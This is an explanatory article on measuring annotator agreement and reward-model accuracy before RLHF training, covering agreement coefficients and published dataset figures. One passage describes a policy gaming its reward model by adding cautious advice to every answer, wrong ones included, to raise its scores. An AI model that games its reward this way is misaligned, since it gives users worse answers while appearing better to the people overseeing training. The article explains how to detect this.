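# Measuring annotator agreement and reward-model accuracy before training on a preference model

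## What is a preference model, and why measure it before training against it?

A preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Much of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers train it on comparisons, in which someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then use its scores as the target for training a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI made it famous with InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022.

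Comparisons are useful because most people can say which of two answers they like better, while nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, and writing an ideal answer takes time and skill. But the language model then trains toward the output of a reward model that learned from a limited number of judgments by people who do not always agree, so the reward model's errors become part of the target. Measuring first means checking the labels and the reward model's predictions before paying for the last and most expensive step, training the language model.

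### One comparison, from prompt to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. In the example's prompt, a user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

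An annotator can be a person or another AI model with a prompt that tells it how to judge. Some collection interfaces ask only which answer is better, while others also ask how much better it is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces a choice and a five-point scale that allows a tie. He says almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The PRISM comparison would then record only that the second answer beat the first, and not whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the cautious advice at the end, any of which would explain the choice. The reward model can learn which of these matters only from many other comparisons.

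To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. The model processes the prompt and the answer together. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the score is the output at the answer's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and developers ignore the outputs at earlier tokens.

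The last stage trains the language model itself, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy to raise its scores. In the basic version of the procedure, no human judges these answers, so the annotator's view of the South African question affects the policy only through what the reward model learned from it.

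### From scores to probabilities

Something has to connect a score to a label. The usual connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the reward-model version by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, which lets the score take any value, negative ones included. For answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

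P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 3.1 and the Zuma answer 1.1. The difference is 2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88, so the model predicts about an 88% chance that an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer.

The remaining 12% for the other answer is not necessarily a mistake in the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats reward learning as fitting scores whose probabilities approximate a population's preferences. On that reading, about 12 annotators in 100 would choose the Zuma answer. The formula assumes that everybody's labels come from one set of scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, so a single score is a compromise among them.

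Training uses the same probability. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label that the annotator actually chose:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

In the example the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator had picked Zuma, the same scores would have given a loss of about 2.13. Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of about 0.69, whichever answer the annotator picked. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of comparisons by raising the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the strongest push where the current scores are most wrong.

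Both formulas use only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability and no loss, so a score of 3.1 means nothing alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, its calibration, and the behaviour of what is built with it, and not interpreting the raw score as an absolute amount of quality. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often annotators prefer each answer. For instance, when it gives the higher-scored answer an 88% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that answer about 88% of the time.

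### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test comparisons on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred. The reward model above is correct on the PRISM comparison, and it would still be correct if the scores were 1.2 and 1.1. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, whereas the training loss also depends on how far apart the scores are.

A reward model that scored answers at random would be right 50% of the time on pairs, but this figure depends on the test's format. Most items in *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and random scoring gets 25% on those. A score of 60% is therefore much further above chance on that benchmark than on pairs.

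The choice of test comparisons also matters. *OR Else* (2026), a paper about a new algorithm for training policies, shows how low accuracy can be in published work. Its reward model is a small frozen language model with a trainable part of about a million parameters. After three passes over 8,000 comparisons, it reached 60–61% accuracy on those same comparisons. Accuracy on new comparisons is likely to be lower, and guessing would already give 50%. The paper used this reward model, unchanged, for every training run. That is defensible for comparing algorithms on a common target, but the model would be a poor starting point for someone who wants a better chatbot.

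### How the scores reach the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which changes no parameters. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert gives an example in which four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and best-of-four returns the first. If developers instead fine-tune the policy on the winners from many prompts, the method is called rejection sampling. A larger n tends to raise the winning score, which helps as long as high scores go with good answers, but it also raises the chance that the reward model has overrated the winner.

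Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. Lambert describes the loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey above. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm judges whether a score is high or low against a baseline. In RLOO, the baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. With the four scores above, the first answer is 0.37 above its baseline of 0.33, so it becomes more likely. The last is 0.30 below its baseline of 0.50, so it becomes less likely. Then the policy generates new answers and the loop repeats, often for thousands of batches. PPO, which many early systems used, gets its baseline from an additional model that predicts the expected score,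 and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. GRPO compares answers within a group much as RLOO does and typically keeps PPO's limit.

Nothing in that loop stops the policy from drifting into very strange text if strange text happens to score highly. The usual restraint is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the same book Lambert gives the form in which trainers estimate it. They sample answers from the current policy, take the logarithm of each answer's probability under that policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under a frozen copy of the initial policy, and average. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. The quantity that training maximises is then:

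reward-model score − λ × KL divergence from the initial policy

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with λ at 0.05 the answer contributes a deduction of about 0.15. The penalty is largest where the policy often produces answers that the initial policy would almost never have produced. It does not depend on quality, so a bad answer that the initial policy already gave fairly often incurs little penalty.

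The penalty remains standard in training against a reward model but is becoming less common elsewhere. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists recent recipes for agents that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that omit it, and many recipes for mathematical reasoning dropped it earlier. Much of that training takes its reward from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

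Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. In place of a reward model's score, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the initial policy. Label quality matters just as much in DPO, but developers have no reward model to test before they start training the policy.

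### What can go wrong, and what would detect it

The labels can be inconsistent. If a second annotator had chosen the Zuma answer, the reward model would have learned something else from the same two texts. Agreement is how often two or more annotators, working independently, give the same comparisons the same labels, corrected for the matches that random labelling would produce. Measuring it doesn't require a reward model, so it can be done first, while there is still time to rewrite the instructions or replace part of the data. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches.

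The reward model can also predict badly even when the labels are perfectly consistent, because it is too small, has seen too few comparisons, or has learned a shortcut such as "the longer answer wins". The test is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, first on all of them and then on slices, which are defined subsets such as the comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy a reward model can reach, because no model can match labels that contradict one another.

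Suppose the reward model has learned from comparisons like the PRISM one that advice to check recent sources is a mark of a good answer. On the test set, this could be harmless or even helpful, because the advice tends to come with correct answers there. But a policy trained against this reward model can learn to add the advice to every answer, including wrong ones, and its scores will rise. Agreement and accuracy on the original comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the answers that cause it did not exist when the annotators did their work. To detect it, developers need answers from the policy under training, or from best-of-n with a large n, and a judgment of those answers that does not come from the same reward model. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train the reward model to classify preferences correctly but want a good policy.

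Even if only the final policy matters, the earlier measurements are useful because they take less compute than training and help explain failures. Scoring a few thousand held-out comparisons takes one pass of one model, while PPO keeps four models in memory (the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the model that predicts scores) and has to generate new answers throughout. A policy may give bad answers after training because the labels were contradictory, because the reward model never learned the labels, or because optimization went past the point where the reward model could be trusted. These problems have different remedies, and it is hard to tell from the finished policy which one is needed.

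### An invented audit

Suppose a team has trained a reward model and held out 1,000 comparisons from the training data. Two annotators independently label all the comparisons and agree on 730 of them, or 73%. The team uses the first annotator's labels as the test labels. The reward model gives the higher score to that annotator's preferred answer on 750 comparisons, so its accuracy is 75%.

The reward model matches the first annotator on 750 of the 1,000 comparisons, slightly more often than the second annotator does. The team might conclude that it has learned all it can from such labels and start training the policy, or might worry that it is wrong on a quarter of the comparisons. To judge either conclusion, the team has to know how much of the 73% agreement between annotators two careless annotators would have reached by luck, and how high any reward model could have scored against these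 labels. It also has to know whether the 250 misses fall mostly on comparisons where the annotators disagreed or on those where they agreed, and whether they cluster in one kind of answer. Finally, it has to ask how far accuracy on existing pairs of answers carries over to the answers a policy will write once it trains against the reward model's scores.

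## How is agreement between annotators calculated?

Two annotators who chose at random would still agree on about half of all comparisons, or about 500 of the 1,000 in the invented audit. The audit's annotators agreed on 730. Several coefficients measure how far agreement exceeds chance, and they differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement (a in the formulas below) is the share of comparisons labelled by both annotators where their labels match. It was 0.73 in the audit.

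With three or more annotators, papers calculate agreement in two ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the items on which all annotators agree, while other papers average over pairs of annotators. Suppose three annotators label every comparison and are unanimous on 60% of them. The other 40% are two-to-one splits, in which one of the three pairs agrees. The average agreement between pairs is then 0.60 + 0.40/3, or about 73%, so this 60% reflects the same level of agreement as the audit's 73%.

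Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known correction for chance in 1960:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Cohen estimated c from each annotator's own labelling rates, on the assumption that the two label independently. If one annotator picks answer A in a share p of the comparisons and the other picks it in a share q, then:

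c = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

In preference data, a program can randomly choose which answer is labeled A. Neither annotator then has a reason to pick A more often than B, so p, q and c are all about one half, and kappa becomes (a − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2a − 1. The audit's 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. This shortcut is still close when annotators pick one label somewhat more often. If both picked A 60% of the time, c would be 0.52 and kappa would be 0.44.

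Kappa depends on how the labels are named. Suppose every comparison sets a strong model against a weak one, and the team records "strong" or "weak" in place of A or B. If both annotators prefer the strong model 80% of the time, the chance agreement c rises to 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16, even though the judgments are unchanged. This lower value measures whether the annotators agree about which comparisons the weak model won, after allowing for how often it loses. A reward model has to learn both that the strong model usually wins and when it doesn't, so randomly assigned A and B labels suit preference data better.

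### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. For a comparison with m labels, of which n₁ choose A and n₂ choose B, the share of annotator pairs that agree is:

[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

The average of this share over all comparisons replaces a. Chance agreement is the square of A's share of everyone's pooled labels plus the square of B's. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Every comparison needs the same number of labels, which is inconvenient when dozens of annotators each label a small part of a dataset.

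Krippendorff's alpha copes with such gaps. It comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as news reports, and it starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For two annotators and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here d is the number of items on which the annotators differ, n is the total number of labels from both annotators, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of 0 and 1 labels. In his example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and differ on four. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / 84, or 0.095. Agreeing on six of the ten items is barely better than chance here, because both annotators mostly answer 0.

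Cohen's kappa for the same labels is 0.091. Krippendorff's alpha pools both annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement and corrects for small samples, while kappa does neither. The difference is negligible with 1,000 comparisons and similar labelling rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, treats the two coefficients as mathematically equivalent for two annotators with complete labels, which is only approximately right.

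In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave out 7 of the 48 possible ratings. He compares all pairs of ratings within each item and weights the pairs so that each rating counts once. He excludes items with only one rating. Alpha depends on how he measures the distance between two ratings. It is 0.743 if all differences count equally, 0.815 if the ratings are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if the distance is the squared numerical difference. A paper that reports "alpha" for ratings on a scale therefore has to state which distance it used.

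Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, in this case between two annotators. It keeps Cohen's formula but replaces a and c with the observed and expected average credit. On a scale with k points, labels i and j receive a linear credit of 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1), or a quadratic credit of 1 − (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

Quadratic weighting can mislead on preference scales. On the eight-point scale that forces a choice, 4 means that the first answer is slightly better and 5 means that the second is. If one annotator answers 4 and another answers 5, the pair receives a credit of 0.98, even though the two answers produce opposite training labels. Answers of 1 and 4 receive only 0.82, although they produce the same label. If developers reduce the scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, they need to measure agreement on that reduced label, whatever the weighted kappa is.

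Some scales do not run from worse to better. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five researchers rate a chemistry assistant's answers. One of their questions offered "below target", "on target" and "above target", and they note that a weighted kappa does not strictly suit this scale because its two ends are opposite failures.

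Kilem Gwet's AC1 again has the form (a − c) / (1 − c), with a different chance term. For two labels, where π is the share of all labels that are A:

c = 2 × π × (1 − π)

AC1's chance term is one half when the labels are balanced, so AC1 for the audit is also 0.46. The term shrinks toward zero as one label comes to dominate, whereas Cohen's chance term grows toward one. A version called AC2 handles ordered scales.

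The data usually narrow the choice, as James's overview of the coefficients makes clear:

| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scale | A tie counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | two, or averaged over pairs | leave those items out | no | a third label |
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | no | a third label |
| Weighted kappa | two | no | yes | the scale's midpoint |
| Fleiss' kappa | three or more | no | no | a third label |
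| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | yes | yes | a third label or the midpoint |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | yes | only as AC2 | a third label |

The choice hardly affects the value for ordinary preference comparisons with random label names. It matters a great deal when one answer is rare, as with the "safe" and "unsafe" labels that many teams collect alongside preferences.

### When one label is rare

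Suppose two annotators mark 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe. Both mark 940 as safe and 10 as unsafe. They disagree on the other 50, and each marks 25 of those as unsafe. Raw agreement is 95%.

Each annotator marks 965 answers as safe, so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.965² + 0.035², or 0.932. Kappa is (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26 using unrounded inputs. Gwet's chance agreement is 2 × 0.965 × 0.035, or 0.068, so AC1 is (0.950 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) calls such a low kappa despite high agreement a paradox and recommends AC1.

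The result is less paradoxical than the name suggests, because kappa and percentage agreement are useful for different purposes. Of the 35 answers that one annotator marked as unsafe, the other confirmed only 10. That should worry anyone who wants to train a model to recognise unsafe answers, and the low kappa is a fair warning. However, replacing the first annotator's labels with the second's would leave 950 of the 1,000 labels unchanged. For a team that only wants to know how much the labels depend on who assigned them, 95% is the relevant figure, and AC1 stays close to it.

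AC1 also has a weakness here, because it barely distinguishes the real annotators from annotators who guess. If two annotators each marked 35 answers as unsafe at random, they would agree on about 93% of the answers. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.93, close to the real annotators' 0.95. The difference in kappa is much clearer, at 0 versus 0.26, but a few answers can change kappa substantially. If the annotators had agreed on "unsafe" for just five of the 50 split cases, it would have risen from 0.26 to 0.38.

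*ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating question-answering systems, notes that when both annotators give every item the same single label, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero, while AC1 remains defined.

AI annotators often produce such extremes. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated chatbot answers into five languages and checked whether each AI judge gave the same verdict on all six versions. On answers that gave advice in regulated fields or helped with automated decisions, the judge Command-A matched itself 98.67% of the time on whether the answer was safe, with an alpha of 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself 98.74% of the time on whether the answer explained itself, with an alpha of 0.97. The raw figures are nearly identical, but Haiku's verdicts included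 enough of both labels to show that it could tell answers apart. GPT-4o mini matched itself 100% of the time on refusals, with no alpha to report. The arithmetic is the same for two annotators as for one judge compared with itself.

Ordered scales have a similar problem when nearly all ratings fall close together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of written justifications, and 92% of their paired scores lay within one point of each other. Yet alpha was −0.043, because the scores varied so little between items that the small differences between annotators were as large as chance would produce.

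*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on both a balanced label and a rare one. The balanced label is which of two competing lists of search results an annotator preferred. Three of the study's 46 paid annotators graded the documents in each pair of lists, and the researchers calculated each annotator's preference from those grades instead of asking for it directly. Pairs of annotators agreed on the preferred list in 72.1% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421. The shortcut 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of cases in which pairs agreed, would give 0.442.

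The same annotators also judged whether each document fully resolved the query, and they said yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa on this question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, both of which correspond to raw agreement of about 88%. The two labels therefore have almost the same kappa but differ by about 16 percentage points in raw agreement, and readers couldn't see how they differ from a report that gave only kappa or only AC1. Reports should include the share of each label and the raw agreement alongside any coefficient, because readers can calculate the other coefficients from them.

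### What the cut-offs are worth

Most reports also describe the number with an adjective. The usual ones come from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. The bands are now often treated as rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, gives 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong, without citing a source for either.

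Krippendorff's limits are stricter. Content analysts who follow him rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.67 and 0.80. He wanted to know whether coded data can be trusted as a record of the texts, so that another team with the same instructions would reach the same findings.

The audit's 0.46 is "moderate" by the first standard and unusable by the second. With balanced labels, an alpha of 0.67 requires raw agreement of about 83.5%, and 0.80 requires 90%, levels that preference data on open-ended answers seldom reach. Such data may still be worth training on. A content analyst may report individual codes or small counts as findings, but a reward model fits thousands of comparisons at once, so annotators' independent errors partly cancel out. Disagreement that follows a pattern, such as two groups of annotators with opposite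 tastes, does not cancel out, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement is present.

The value also depends on whether it describes one label or an average. Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for single grades of a document, which is below Krippendorff's limit. Their analysis used the mean grade from at least three annotators, and those means had a reliability of 0.802, measured as an intraclass correlation (the expected correlation between the means of two independent panels). The means were more reliable because averaging removed part of the individual variation, not because the grades themselves had improved.

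A team can also raise kappa by choosing easier comparisons. Suppose annotators agree 95% of the time on the half of the comparisons where one answer is plainly broken, and 51% of the time on the rest. Raw agreement is 73% and kappa is 0.46, the same as if they agreed 73% of the time on every kind of comparison. Replacing the difficult half with more comparisons like the easy ones would raise kappa to 0.90, but the reward model would learn nothing about choosing between two decent answers.

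Applying one set of bands to different coefficients also causes confusion. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to use the Landis and Koch bands for AC1.

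A better benchmark is the agreement that careful annotators reach on the same task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. They used the experts' median weighted kappa, 0.58, as their threshold for high agreement because, they said, the standard bands are arbitrary. They also compared other annotators with the experts on each question. Expert agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions, so a single threshold would have been too lenient for some and impossible to meet for others. A team with preference data can set its own benchmarks by having its most experienced annotators independently label a few hundred comparisons.

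### Designing the agreement study

Labelling everything twice doubles the cost, so most teams give several labels to only part of the data. That part should be a random sample of the comparisons that will train and test the reward model. Measured agreement will be too low for the dataset as a whole if managers send only disputed cases to a second annotator, and too high if they use a fixed set of clear quality-control items. A team that wants extra precision on a small category, such as medical questions, can oversample it and then weight the results by the category's real share of the data. The second annotator must not see the first label.

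It helps to mix the pairings so that each annotator shares comparisons with several others. With fixed pairs, it is hard to tell whether low agreement comes from a careless annotator or a difficult batch of prompts.

Agreement should also be reported separately for each type of question. Granqvist and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 for whether an answer was complete and between 0.12 and 0.27 for their other three questions. Pooling all four gave 0.54. The pooled figure is higher than the average of the four because the questions had different typical answers, so annotators agree to some extent just by knowing which question they are answering.

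Randomising the answer order justifies the chance term of one half, and each annotator should get an independently shuffled order. If two annotators see the same order and both tend to click the left answer, they will agree for a reason unrelated to the text. With separate shuffles, this tendency lowers their agreement, as it should. The software has to store both the chosen answer and its screen position so that the team can calculate agreement on the answers and check for position bias.

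A team should show each annotator a few comparisons again later, without warning and with the answers swapped. This measures whether annotators agree with themselves, which separates careless or wavering labels from stable differences of opinion. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five of their 30 questions and found an average exact match of 0.82. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a team with thousands of comparisons can easily repeat a few hundred.

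A team needs a rule for counting ties before anyone looks at the results. Suppose two annotators judge 1,000 comparisons and may answer "about equal". They pick the same winner on 620, pick opposite winners on 130, and both call a tie on 50. On the other 200, one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Each annotator calls 150 ties and splits the rest evenly between A and B. If "tie" counts as a third label, raw agreement is 67% and kappa is 0.46. If a tie against a winner gets half credit, weighted kappa is 0.53. If the team drops every comparison on which anyone called a tie, raw agreement is 83% and kappa is 0.65. All three methods are legitimate, but the last leaves out a quarter of the comparisons, probably the closest ones.

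The effect can be larger in practice. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotator assess legal answers on several qualities and derived preferences from its assessments. Discarding ties left 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. The labels of other AI annotators preserved the preferred answer in 91.7% of these pairs, reversed it in 1.2%, and supported neither direction in the remaining 7% or so. Agreement looks excellent, but it covers only the third of the comparisons in which the first annotator had seen a difference.

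### How precise is the result?

A coefficient from a sample needs a confidence interval. If the audit's 1,000 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 76% for its 73% agreement and 0.40 to 0.52 for kappa. In the safety example, raw agreement is precise to about one and a half percentage points, but the interval for kappa is roughly 0.12 to 0.40 because kappa depends on the 60 answers that at least one annotator marked as unsafe.

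Comparisons are rarely independent, because several often share a prompt and a vague prompt causes disagreement in all of them. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons come from 200 prompts with five each, and matches within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the interval for raw agreement widens from about ±2.8 points to ±3.7.

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval without a formula. A program draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, keeps every comparison and label that belongs to each drawn prompt, and recalculates the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single labels would split up the pairs of labels whose agreement is being measured, and would treat five comparisons from one prompt as independent. Schmidt and colleagues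 resampled whole queries 2,000 times for most of their intervals. Their kappa of 0.421 has an interval from 0.335 to 0.505, which overlaps both the "fair" and "moderate" ranges on Landis and Koch's scale.

To estimate how well other people from the same pool would agree, the team can treat the annotators as a sample too. The program draws annotators with replacement, as it does prompts, and compares labels only between different people, since a person drawn twice would agree perfectly with their own copy. A simpler check recalculates agreement with one annotator left out at a time. When Schmidt and colleagues did this, alpha for single grades stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no individual was responsible for the result. Neither method is possible with only two annotators, as in the audit. Its interval from 70% to 76% therefore describes how often those two people would agree on more comparisons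 of the same kind, and a third annotator could agree with either of them much less.

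## How often do annotators agree on real preference data, and why do they disagree?

The 73% agreement in the invented audit is within the usual range. In most published data with two answers per comparison, annotators choose the same answer about 60% to 77% of the time. Much of the variation comes from differences in the studies' rules about who labels, what they can choose and which labels researchers drop before calculating agreement.

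### Published figures

The early figures are raw agreement rates. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to choose the best of four texts. Two annotators made the same choice 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of summaries instead, and two annotators agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. On one subset, annotators agreed with the researchers more often (77%) than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

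Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they report that the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening evidently did not guarantee higher agreement. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, and called this agreement poor.

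Newer datasets mostly report weighted kappa. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three annotators rate each answer on a five-point scale. The annotators also compared the two answers directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released those choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 40,000 comparisons, with specialist annotators for science, code and 13 languages. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated kappa for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2 with its discarded annotations restored.

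Two smaller studies varied the question that annotators answered. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall preference with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students both rate and compare answers from Anthropic's dataset.

| Source | Who agrees with whom | Choices and ties | Statistic | Agreement |
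|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | two annotators | best of four | raw | 38%, 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two annotators | ties excluded | raw | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | two annotators | pairs from rankings of 4 to 9 answers | raw | 72.6%, 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | researcher and crowdworker | two answers | raw | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers | one overall preference | raw | 61.65% |
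| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | four annotators | ties allowed | weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | three to five annotators | difference between ratings; equal ratings tie | weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | three to five annotators | no tie option | weighted kappa | 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | two students | ties allowed | raw; weighted kappa | 59%; 0.40 |
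| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | the three closest of three to five annotators | no tie option | weighted kappa | 0.890 after filtering |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The HelpSteer2 team and Zhang and colleagues published seven kappas, from 0.389 to 0.878, for largely the same pairs of answers in that dataset. Agreement on helpfulness ratings started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of outlying annotations, and reached 0.791 after the team dropped the answers with the widest remaining disagreement. By then, the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of all annotations.

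Filtering alone raised agreement on the direct choices from 0.489 to 0.878. Annotators scored each comparison −3, −2 or −1 if they preferred the first answer, and 1, 2 or 3 if they preferred the second. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. They also dropped any comparison whose rounded average was zero. Together, these rules remove every comparison where the three remaining annotators disagree about which answer is better. Their scores would have to be a mix of −1 and 1, because any other opposite pair is more than two points apart, and three such scores average one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero. The 0.878 therefore reflects only how closely the remaining annotators agree on the strength of the preference.

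Keeping only the closest annotations can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will match, so the three closest labels always agree. The six-point scale makes the effect less extreme. The filtered labels may still be good training data, but a team cannot use their kappa to estimate how often two new annotators would agree.

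*HelpSteer3-Preference* lists its 0.890 beside the older dataset's 0.878, but the 0.890 includes comparisons that average to zero and the 0.878 excludes them. The closer counterpart is 0.843, the older dataset's value with those comparisons included. The multilingual subset has a kappa of 0.857, against about 0.90 for the others, but the subsets aren't quite comparable because the multilingual one came from a different vendor, whose annotators more often answered "slightly better". Weighted kappa tends to rise when annotators use the ends of the scale, so a vendor that encourages more decisive ratings can raise it without changing which responses win.

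Raw agreement also depends on the number of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers in the four-way study agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Chance agreement among four options is 25%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. That is almost the same as the audit's kappa, even though the audit's raw agreement was 73%.

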